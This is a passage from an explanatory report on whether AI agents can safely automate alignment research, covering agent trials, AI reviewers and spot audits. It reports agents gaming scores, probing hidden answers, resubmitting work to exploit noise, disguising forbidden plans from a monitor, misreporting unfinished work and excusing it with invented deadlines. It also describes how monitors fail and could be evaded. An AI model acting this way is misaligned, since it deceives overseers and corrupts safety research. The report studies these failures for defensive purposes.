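This depends partly on how much researchers can learn about much more capable models from experiments on today's, and on how gradually models improve. Experience with Agent N is a reasonable guide to Agent N+1 if the new model is only slightly more capable, but after a large jump the new model may be able to do things that no earlier test covered. One commenter under the note found it reassuring that AI progress has so far been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. But small steps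 only help if each assessment is right, since a missed flaw in one model could affect the research on all its successors.

### Some safety research is easier to judge

Whether agents can safely take over alignment research also depends on which part they do. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it.

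| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They check whether a score improved | Reducing how often a model cheats |
| "Normal science" | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a model's hidden goal |
| "Conceptual research" | They think and argue about it | Working out how a future system might become dangerous |

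Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research by how people can check it, rather than by the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test its predictions, so Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one in fields such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where experts continue to disagree.

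He is therefore fairly optimistic about handing experimental alignment research to agents. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a model as often as they like, look inside the model, and get results much faster than a biologist could. Many of the experiments also need less computing power than capabilities research. Agents could use experimental research to improve the methods for checking conceptual research, for instance by testing which forms of AI assistance help people find mistakes.

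In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. The reader had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals and found very different numbers, which are of no use until someone interprets them. Carlsmith's definition partly answers the objection, because further experiments can test an interpretation. But someone still has to notice that an interpretation needs testing, and an agent aiming to make its work look finished may not.

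Carlsmith is closer to Bowkis and colleagues than his optimism suggests. He thinks the argument that a model is safe to use is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. Agents could therefore do most of the experiments well and still leave the company with a final judgement it can't check.

### Is AI research really the harder case?

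People make correlated errors too, as the history of the aether shows. Human safety researchers read the same papers, use the same methods and often work for companies that want to release their models. But their training and careers differ, and some can build a reputation by proving others wrong. Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but less evidence that an AI is. A reviewer who trusts the author's effort can skip checks that would otherwise be necessary.

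AI-written research doesn't have to be as reliable as human research to be worth using. Carlsmith worries that AI could rapidly speed up work on capabilities while safety still depends on a few slow human researchers. If companies won't slow down, careful human work may arrive too late, and imperfect AI research could be the better option.

Much safety work also has measurable outcomes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. They respond directly to Bowkis and colleagues that their setting uses a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a fix works. The agents made progress on these problems in trials.

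This is a good answer for known faults that have good tests, but not for the whole assessment, because someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks cover everything that matters and whether a better score reflects better behaviour in use. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) similarly distinguishes common failures, which researchers can quantify, from the success of alignment research, which it calls "enormously challenging" to measure.

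Parts of capabilities research are also hard to check. An agent asked for a plan to build more powerful AI might flatter its employer's mistaken ideas, and the plan would fail. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, because such failures slow down capabilities research and give companies a commercial reason to improve how they check work. But a failed training run usually loses the company money and time, and it can then try again. A mistake in a safety assessment could do much more harm. The improvements might also come too late, if companies first automate the work they can measure and get to the rest only once they have much more powerful systems. Carlsmith told commenters that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate.

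People may also learn to distrust AI-written research. Anyone who has seen agents make up results will give their papers less weight, so a million papers might change a sensible reader's mind no more than a few thousand would. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This seems plausible for careful readers, but the company would still lack the evidence it needs to deploy. In the example of the ten studies, a reader who allows for a 10% chance of a shared flaw will report a 9% chance of scheming. That estimate may be well calibrated, but the risk is far too high to justify deployment, so a company in a hurry would have a reason to prefer a less sceptical reader.

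### Training agents for work that people cannot grade

If human approval is an unreliable guide to the quality of hard-to-check work, training agents on approval won't reliably make them good at that work. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives, and neither is ready.

One is generalisation, which means training agents on similar tasks that people can grade and relying on the skill to carry over. For example, a company that wants agents to design experiments that reveal dishonesty could train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The predictions are easy to grade, and an agent that makes them well may have learned a lot about why models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will have learned to predict bad measurements. The company also can't directly check whether the skill carried over if nobody can grade the real task.

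Bowkis and colleagues think progress on this problem requires either a much better theory of how models generalise or a better way to grade the real task. Others expect that training on more tasks with checkable answers will solve it, and point out that models already write well although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models' success at writing is little evidence about tasks where people misjudge the work.

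The other approach is scalable oversight, a group of methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Most split a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until they reach one step that decides whether it is true, and a person judges only that step.

However, some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about Agent N+1. People then have to combine the answers. This is simple if the claim is a chain of logical steps, each of which is true or false. But the parts of a safety assessment are probability estimates that may share a flaw, and there is no good method yet for combining them. Splitting up the work could therefore recreate the problem of the ten studies.

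Splitting up the work also has limits if the judges know too little. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, however finely the work was divided. He thinks AI research at the level of the best human experts is substantially easier to check than superhuman research, and expert-level research may be enough to get started.

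Researchers could test these methods now on questions whose answers are known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts a task that only experts can judge well, then measuring how much each method helps them. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses agents to look for them. The results would show what kinds of error get past each form of review, although errors hidden on purpose may differ from those careless agents make.

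## What have trials of automated safety research shown?

AI agents have done well on safety problems where a number measures success. In two trials that Anthropic published in 2026, agents found training methods that scored higher than people's ideas on the same tests. But some agents gamed the scoring, and a method from the first trial made no measurable difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Runs at another organisation went badly when the task was open-ended and the agents could raise their scores by luck. None of these trials measured how many errors remained in the research the agents wrote.

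### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

Early in 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) described an agent that trains models to avoid known faults, such as political bias. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) described agents working on a more open-ended problem. A weak model labels a set of examples, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels without seeing the correct answers. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

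The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the same student gets when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best possible score is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, or 0.25.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, which came to 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and they shared results and code through a forum. The copies reached 0.97.

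This comparison favours the agents. The two people tuned existing published methods, while the agents could invent their own and spent far more hours on the problem. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, the data researchers use to choose between methods.

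### The shortcuts they tried

Some agents got better scores without solving the problem:

- On a maths task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On a coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary.
- Agents trained many copies of a model with different random settings, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation.
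- Agents worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. They did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the trial, reports that the team disqualified the shortcuts it detected on the maths and coding tasks.

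Testing on harder examples of the same task did not reliably expose these tricks. Some shortcuts from the maths and coding tasks also worked on test questions from a different source, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The team took two methods that agents had found on the chat task and tried them on maths and coding. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding. The best method's success on maths is good evidence that its 0.97 on the chat task was not mainly luck.

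The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective" method, but according to the technical account it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so its failure doesn't show that the best method would fail too. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the production model, but also found that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

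### Ten known faults

In the August trial, by Chen and colleagues, agents first surveyed the existing research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on each of ten faults for up to 48 hours. The copies proposed ways to train a small open-weight model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. They produced 1,601 methods across the ten faults.

Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the model's result before the new training and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when improvement is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score about 43%, compared with 63% for an ordinary average. If it closed none of the gap on the third, it would score zero.

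| Fault | What the agents tried to reduce | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed measure of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Saying something the model knows is false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool result | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
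| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what the model writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

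All ten faults became less common, but for four of them the best method closed less than half of the gap.

### What guarded against overfitting?

A method that overfits does well on the tests used to develop it and poorly on others. Chen and colleagues told the agents which benchmarks their models would be tested on but never showed them the questions. An agent had to submit a trained model, which a separate program tested. The agents knew that a hidden benchmark would check whether their method worked elsewhere, but they didn't know which benchmark, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

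Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. It could not edit the paper after seeing the results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data or help from a stronger model, and another rejected papers that did not match their code. Such mismatches were the most common fault in the papers from *Into the Unknown*.

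The best method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers then ran open-ended audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to bring out bad behaviour and another scores the responses. The selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

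The hidden benchmarks are good checks on whether a fix works in new but similar situations. They are weaker evidence that it works for the fault in general, because each benchmark had to involve the same cause as the others. For example, lying under pressure and lying when told to may need different fixes, and the deception tests covered only lying under pressure.

The check for side effects was weaker still. A method passed unless it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of around 11 points could pass. The appendix to Anthropic's August version shows that instruction-following got worse for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the training had no real effect and the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall only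 about one time in a thousand. That figure is not exact because the tests shared the same questions, but the training probably did make the model worse at following instructions.

In the August version, Chen and colleagues claimed that the methods preserved general capability. In a later version, they wrote "largely preserving" instead, dropped "reliably" from the title, and narrowed "alignment failures" to "well-characterized alignment failures".

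A third monitor read the full transcripts after each run and found that 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) involved cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the fault it targeted, and none became a reported result. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

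### Why 28 researchers were not a fair comparison

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

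The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not see how it performed and then revise it, as the agents could do repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods per fault, so it probably benefited from luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the side-effects check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and humans. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

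The best human and agent methods for reducing deception both trained the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The agent's advantage may have come from testing and refining this idea rather than from thinking of a better one. Agents also stuck closely to published approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods relied on the same basic technique.

In a separate experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But both groups had read the same human-written research, so the experiment tested only whether one more human idea helped.

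### Training a more capable model

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by one general index. This is closer to the plan in which each model helps to align its successor. The early version had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of data, and the best closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

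This result is impressive because the winning data contained only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 optimised directly for the Petri audits, which had served as an independent test in the main experiments, so a score close to the released model's is not evidence of equally good behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

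### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim covers AI research in general, but OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention may be as small as clarifying a request, but tasks needed more human steering as they became more complex. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

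An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring a success rate, but it probably excludes many tasks that are hard to check. The announcement therefore provides little evidence about how well agents do the kind of safety research that most worries Bowkis and colleagues.

### What happens without a good score?

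Anthropic's trials also leave that question open, because the agents in both were trying to improve a numerical score. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise for when a fault is too new or rare to have a benchmark. They also worry that some faults may appear only when agents work for days, which would make each experiment much slower than a half-hour training run.

Anthropic suggests that progress on the April problem could eventually help, because if people could reliably train a strong model with weak supervision, they could train agents to judge research that is hard to verify. But the researchers knew how well the April methods worked only because they had the correct answers. For hard-to-check research, they would have to trust that a method still worked, and the coding and production results show that methods can fail to carry over.

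*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety research organisation. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred pieces of work. One of the runs was on a task without a clear right answer.

The first task was to teach a model groups of made-up concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone well. The researcher had missed cheating by two agents, which a closer look revealed. One had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and the other had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to benefit from noise in the score. The cheating did not spoil the overall result.

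In the second run, agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. The official test was too easy, so the agents wrote harder ones and eventually produced a correct and useful result. The team considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat went roughly the same way. Agents can evidently do good work without a score to optimise, at least on a task where they can build their own tests.

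The third task had no such test. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers, and AI judges scored the drafts. The agents found that the same text could score 3.0 one time and 5.75 another, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers told the agents to try something new, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The same problem occurred in a longer repeat with a different Claude model. The team acknowledges that asking for evidence for only one side may have encouraged this.

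The first run is direct evidence that someone who knows a project well can misjudge what agents did on it. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the runs went on, which slowed checking. Three examples cannot show how often such runs fail, and the team found some of the misconduct by asking the agents about their goals, which is unreliable.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still play a pivotal role when agents create benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. This is consistent with the August finding that agents did as well without a human idea, because those agents already had benchmarks that people had chosen. The paper also introduces HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate reward hacks, and current agents did not do this well enough.

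## Can one AI catch another's careless work?

An AI reviewer is a different model, or another instance of the same model, that checks an AI's work for faults. Reviewers can be very good at checking specific claims against a record of what happened. In a 2026 test, a reviewer given the agent's transcript and a list of common errors caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims in coding reports. Finding faults in the work itself is harder, and a persuasive write-up can mislead a reviewer. Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because models tend to miss some of the same faults.

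### Setting up a reviewer

The fictitious company's agent opened 31 of 40 billing files and reported that it had reviewed them all. How much an AI reviewer can catch depends on what the company gives it.

| What the reviewer gets | What it can find |
|---|---|
| The report | Claims that contradict each other or look implausible, but not the nine unread files |
| The report and the transcript | That the agent opened only 31 files |
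| The report and the 40 files | Security flaws that the agent missed, if the reviewer does much of the work again |

To catch the agent's wrong explanation of the double charges, the reviewer would have to investigate the bug itself.

The company must also decide what to ask the reviewer to do. "Find where the agent opened each file" is a more definite task than "check this report", which leaves the reviewer to guess what matters. Asking a reviewer to find problems can mislead it. Greenblatt once asked a model to look for issues, and it took the request as a hint that there was one and kept asking him where it was, although there wasn't one.

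Finally, the company has to choose a model to review the work. It could use the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a fresh session, a different model from the same developer, or another developer's model. A fresh session removes the conversation in which the agent justified its choices, but the reviewer still shares the agent's blind spots because they are the same model.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

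Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of all faults. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *r* is the correlation of their misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. If each misses 20% (*m* = 0.2), the formula gives:

| *r* | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
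| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

A company that assumed independence when *r* was really 0.5 would expect 4% of faults to get through, but 12% would.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

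Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Some of the agreement may come from the questions. For example, if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and this will count as a shared mistake.

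Shared mistakes matter when a judge has no answer key and has to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose the judge would also get half of the worker's failed questions wrong. If the two choose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both fail, the judge will pass 30% of the worker's wrong answers, compared with 17% if they agreed only by chance. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong. An older model that checks a newer one may therefore reject good work as well as pass bad work.

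Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are right. The measure subtracts this kind of agreement:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

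In one experiment, nine models judged written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it on this measure, and controlling for accuracy did not remove the pattern. A Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%.

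Goel and colleagues also found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. If this continues, AI reviewers will share more blind spots as people rely on them more. But both studies tested models from early 2025 or earlier on exam questions, so neither gives a value of *r* for reviewers of an agent's work.

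### A second opinion from another company

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much AI reviewers' findings overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of work in Korean, including Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks, and then planted five errors in each. Fresh sessions of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed them, and a program matched their findings to the 150 planted errors.

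In one pair of reviews, Opus found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed only about 54. When two reviewers have different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

and solving it for these counts gives an *r* of about 0.31.

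| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 56.7% |

The mixed pair clearly beat two Opus reviews, but its lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews could be due to chance. That second comparison covers 29 of the 30 pieces because one GPT-5.4 review failed. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model that also differs from Opus, found fewer errors than Opus did.

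Opus reviewed its own work about as well in the original session as in a fresh one. However, asking it for a second pass in the original session gave significantly worse results than a fresh review.

Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors, and omissions were especially hard to find. When GPT-5.4 had the original request as well as the finished work, it found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the places where a required function was missing. This is worrying because skipping part of the job is a common form of careless work. Reviewers from other companies also wrongly flagged unfamiliar tools as nonexistent.

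The exact figures are uncertain. Song worked alone and did not check the matching program by hand. Most of the Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English, but the program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors Opus found. Opus's results also varied a lot: it found 29 errors in its worst set of reviews and 56 in its best.

A blatant error in a document might distract a reviewer from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested for this using copies of scientific papers with four planted errors each. Reviewers detected an error 4.9 percentage points less often when the worst of the other three was blatant than when it was merely clear, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because every copy contained four errors, the test could not show whether reviewers do better when there is only one.

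### Checking a report against the transcript

Reviewers do better when they have a record to check against. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which found unfaithful claims in 37% of sampled coding reports, also describes a reviewer called FaithDetector. It uses GPT-6 Astra and reads the report and the transcript leading up to it. It picks out each checkable claim, compares it with the record and gives its evidence. To guide its search, it uses a list of error types drawn from claims that agents had admitted were wrong.

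The researchers compared it with a simpler reviewer that used the same model and had the same report and transcript, but was asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| F1 for unfaithful claims | 88.9% | 67.9% |
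| F1 for faithful claims | 97.2% | 92.9% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. F1 combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was 93.06%, about 13 percentage points higher than the plain request's. The published rates imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed about 60 of them and the plain request about 195.

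In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page. The saved code used a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector caught the difference, but the simpler reviewer missed it. FaithDetector was also sometimes too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though that installation normally creates it.

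Both reviewers had the transcript, so access to it does not explain the 13-point improvement. The list of error types, checking claims one at a time, or both could explain it, but the researchers did not test them separately. Their labels may also share some of the model's mistakes. FaithDetector checks only whether a report matches the record, so it would probably catch the claim about 40 files but could pass an honest report of a badly designed experiment.

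### Reviewers misled by write-ups

In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes a less encouraging experience with reviewers, partly because he gave them work that was harder to check. He finds that a separate reviewer usually gives a reasonable picture of straightforward work if he tells it not to trust existing descriptions, but he kept running into problems on harder projects.

An agent that launches its own reviewer sometimes writes instructions that make the review much less critical. Greenblatt tentatively thinks this comes from the same learned habit of playing down problems. Reviewers are also much more likely to miss cheating if nobody asks them to look for it and describes the kind to expect.

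Even when Greenblatt told the reviewer to look for exactly the kind of cheating an agent had done, the agent's write-up occasionally convinced the reviewer that the agent had succeeded. He also found that a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. Runs that cheat and exaggerate accomplish less but look better, so choosing the highest-rated run could mean choosing a bad one.

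Agents also made excuses when a reviewer found missing work. They called it a documented limitation, left it for later or cited a deadline that did not exist, and the reviewer often accepted these excuses. The same agents responded much better when a human even hinted that something was missing.

Greenblatt estimates that, in the cases where these problems were worst, the prompts and reviews he tailored to them resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one. These are one user's rough estimates, and he thinks a general-purpose setup without his judgement would have done worse. He also thought a very thorough checklist did more harm than good with Opus 4.6, because it made the agent waste so much time on unproductive steps.

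A reviewer can accept a false claim even when nobody is trying to persuade it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to check numbers from agent-written papers, giving it the text around each number and three possible sources from the agent's files. It accepted 95% of the numbers that had a proper source, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. Among the numbers set aside for testing, Opus 5.5 and a simple matching program both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct.

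### Two judges, two pass rates

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested whether a paper's result depends on which model judges it. They had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the agent-written papers from *Into the Unknown* by the same written criteria that GPT-6 Astra had used. Astra had passed 6 of the 30 for integrity. Opus 5.5 passed 12, including 7 that Astra had failed, and it failed one that Astra had passed.

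Each judge was very consistent when it regraded a paper, so repeating either judge's review would not have revealed the disagreement. The two judges agreed on about 81% of the individual integrity criteria, but this was only modestly better than chance because most of the criteria were easy passes.

Nobody has settled which judge was right. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which would fit a bias towards its own company's models, but the difference between companies was not statistically significant. OpenAI's agents also had very few failures for a lenient judge to overlook. The two judges ran in different agent programs with different access to files, which may explain some of the disagreement.

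Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight ones) in the same order, but they disagreed about 8 of the 30 papers. An AI judge may therefore be more useful for comparing agents than for deciding whether a particular paper is sound.

### When agents work to satisfy the reviewer

A reviewer that does well on a random sample of work may do much worse if the agent can keep trying until something passes. Suppose the reviewer passes all sound work and misses 20% of faulty work. If half of the agent's attempts are sound, about one in six accepted results will be faulty. If the task is so hard that only one attempt in 20 is sound, the agent will make 19 faulty attempts for each sound one. The reviewer will pass 3.8 of those 19 on average, so about four in five accepted results will be faulty.

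| Reviewers | Accepted results that are faulty, if half of attempts are sound | If 1 attempt in 20 is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 79% |
| Two, with *r* = 0.5 | 11% | 70% |
| Two, independent | 4% | 43% |

The reviewers are equally good in both columns. A second reviewer helps, especially an independent one, but on the hard task a large share of accepted results is still faulty. This fits Greenblatt's impression that he sees more cheating when he has agents make many attempts at a task and keeps the best. The agents at Arcadia Impact that kept resubmitting the same blog post also took advantage of repeated attempts.

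Training on a reviewer's verdicts could make this worse. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, much as the *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulator learned to impress its judge. If a reward penalises only false claims, agents could also learn to write vague reports, since those are the safest. The researchers suggest testing any such reward on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious, to see whether it favours the accurate one. They have not tested whether training on FaithDetector's verdicts makes agents more honest.

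A company could keep one reviewer out of training and use it only for a final check. But Greenblatt noticed that his reviewers judged projects somewhat less well when the agents had already been running their own periodic reviews. He suspects that work shaped to satisfy one review process also misleads a slightly different one. Another company's model should be better for this check, though in Song's experiment Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which come from different companies, still missed the same errors more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

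## How much do spot audits and independent tests catch?

A spot audit is a close check of a random sample of finished work. An independent test is a check that does not rely on the worker's own account or tests. Spot audits find common faults with modest effort if the auditor can recognise them, but they will probably miss a fault that occurs once in thousands of items. Independent tests can reveal failures that are not apparent from the worker's report. In Microsoft's tests of business agents, about two thirds of the failed runs looked complete until a program inspected the records the agent had left.

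### How many items to check

Suppose a share *p* of finished items is faulty and a check recognises a fault with probability *q*. A random item then has a chance *pq* of being faulty and getting caught. The chance that *n* checks all find nothing is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ

If 2% of items are faulty and the check is perfect, a company needs to check 149 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If the check detects only four faults in five, the company needs to check 186.

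| Share of items that are faulty | Items needed if *q* = 1 | If *q* = 0.8 | If *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 299 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed is always close to 3/*pq*. It hardly depends on the size of the collection, so 186 checks work about as well for a million reports as for 10,000.

Small collections need slightly fewer checks than the formula gives. The fictitious company's agent left nine of 40 billing files unread. If someone picks ten of the 40 at random and looks for each in the transcript, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them won't appear there. The sample has to come from the company's own list of files, because a sample from the agent's notes would include only files it had opened.

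### What a clean audit can miss

If an audit of 149 items finds no faults, and the auditor would recognise any fault in them, the company can be 95% confident that no more than 2% of all items are faulty. If the auditor recognises only one fault in ten, that limit rises to 20%. If the auditor recognises none, every item could be faulty and the audit would still find nothing, however many items it covered. This is a serious problem for hard-to-check tasks, because an auditor who finds a wrong analysis plausible will pass it.

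Random audits are also poor at finding rare, severe faults. Suppose 10,000 items contain 200 small faults that cost $100 each and one that costs $1 million. An audit of 186 items with *q* = 0.8 will very probably find at least one small fault, but has only a 1.5% chance of finding the expensive one, which accounts for 98% of the total cost. The company could check every high-stakes item, but it would have to know in advance which items those are.

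### What different tests can show

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Whether code works on inputs the agent could not see | Cases the tester did not think of |
| Full rerun | Whether the code and data produce the reported result | A wrong method that gives the same result every time |
| Planted faults | How often a checker recognises a known kind of fault | Faults unlike the planted ones |
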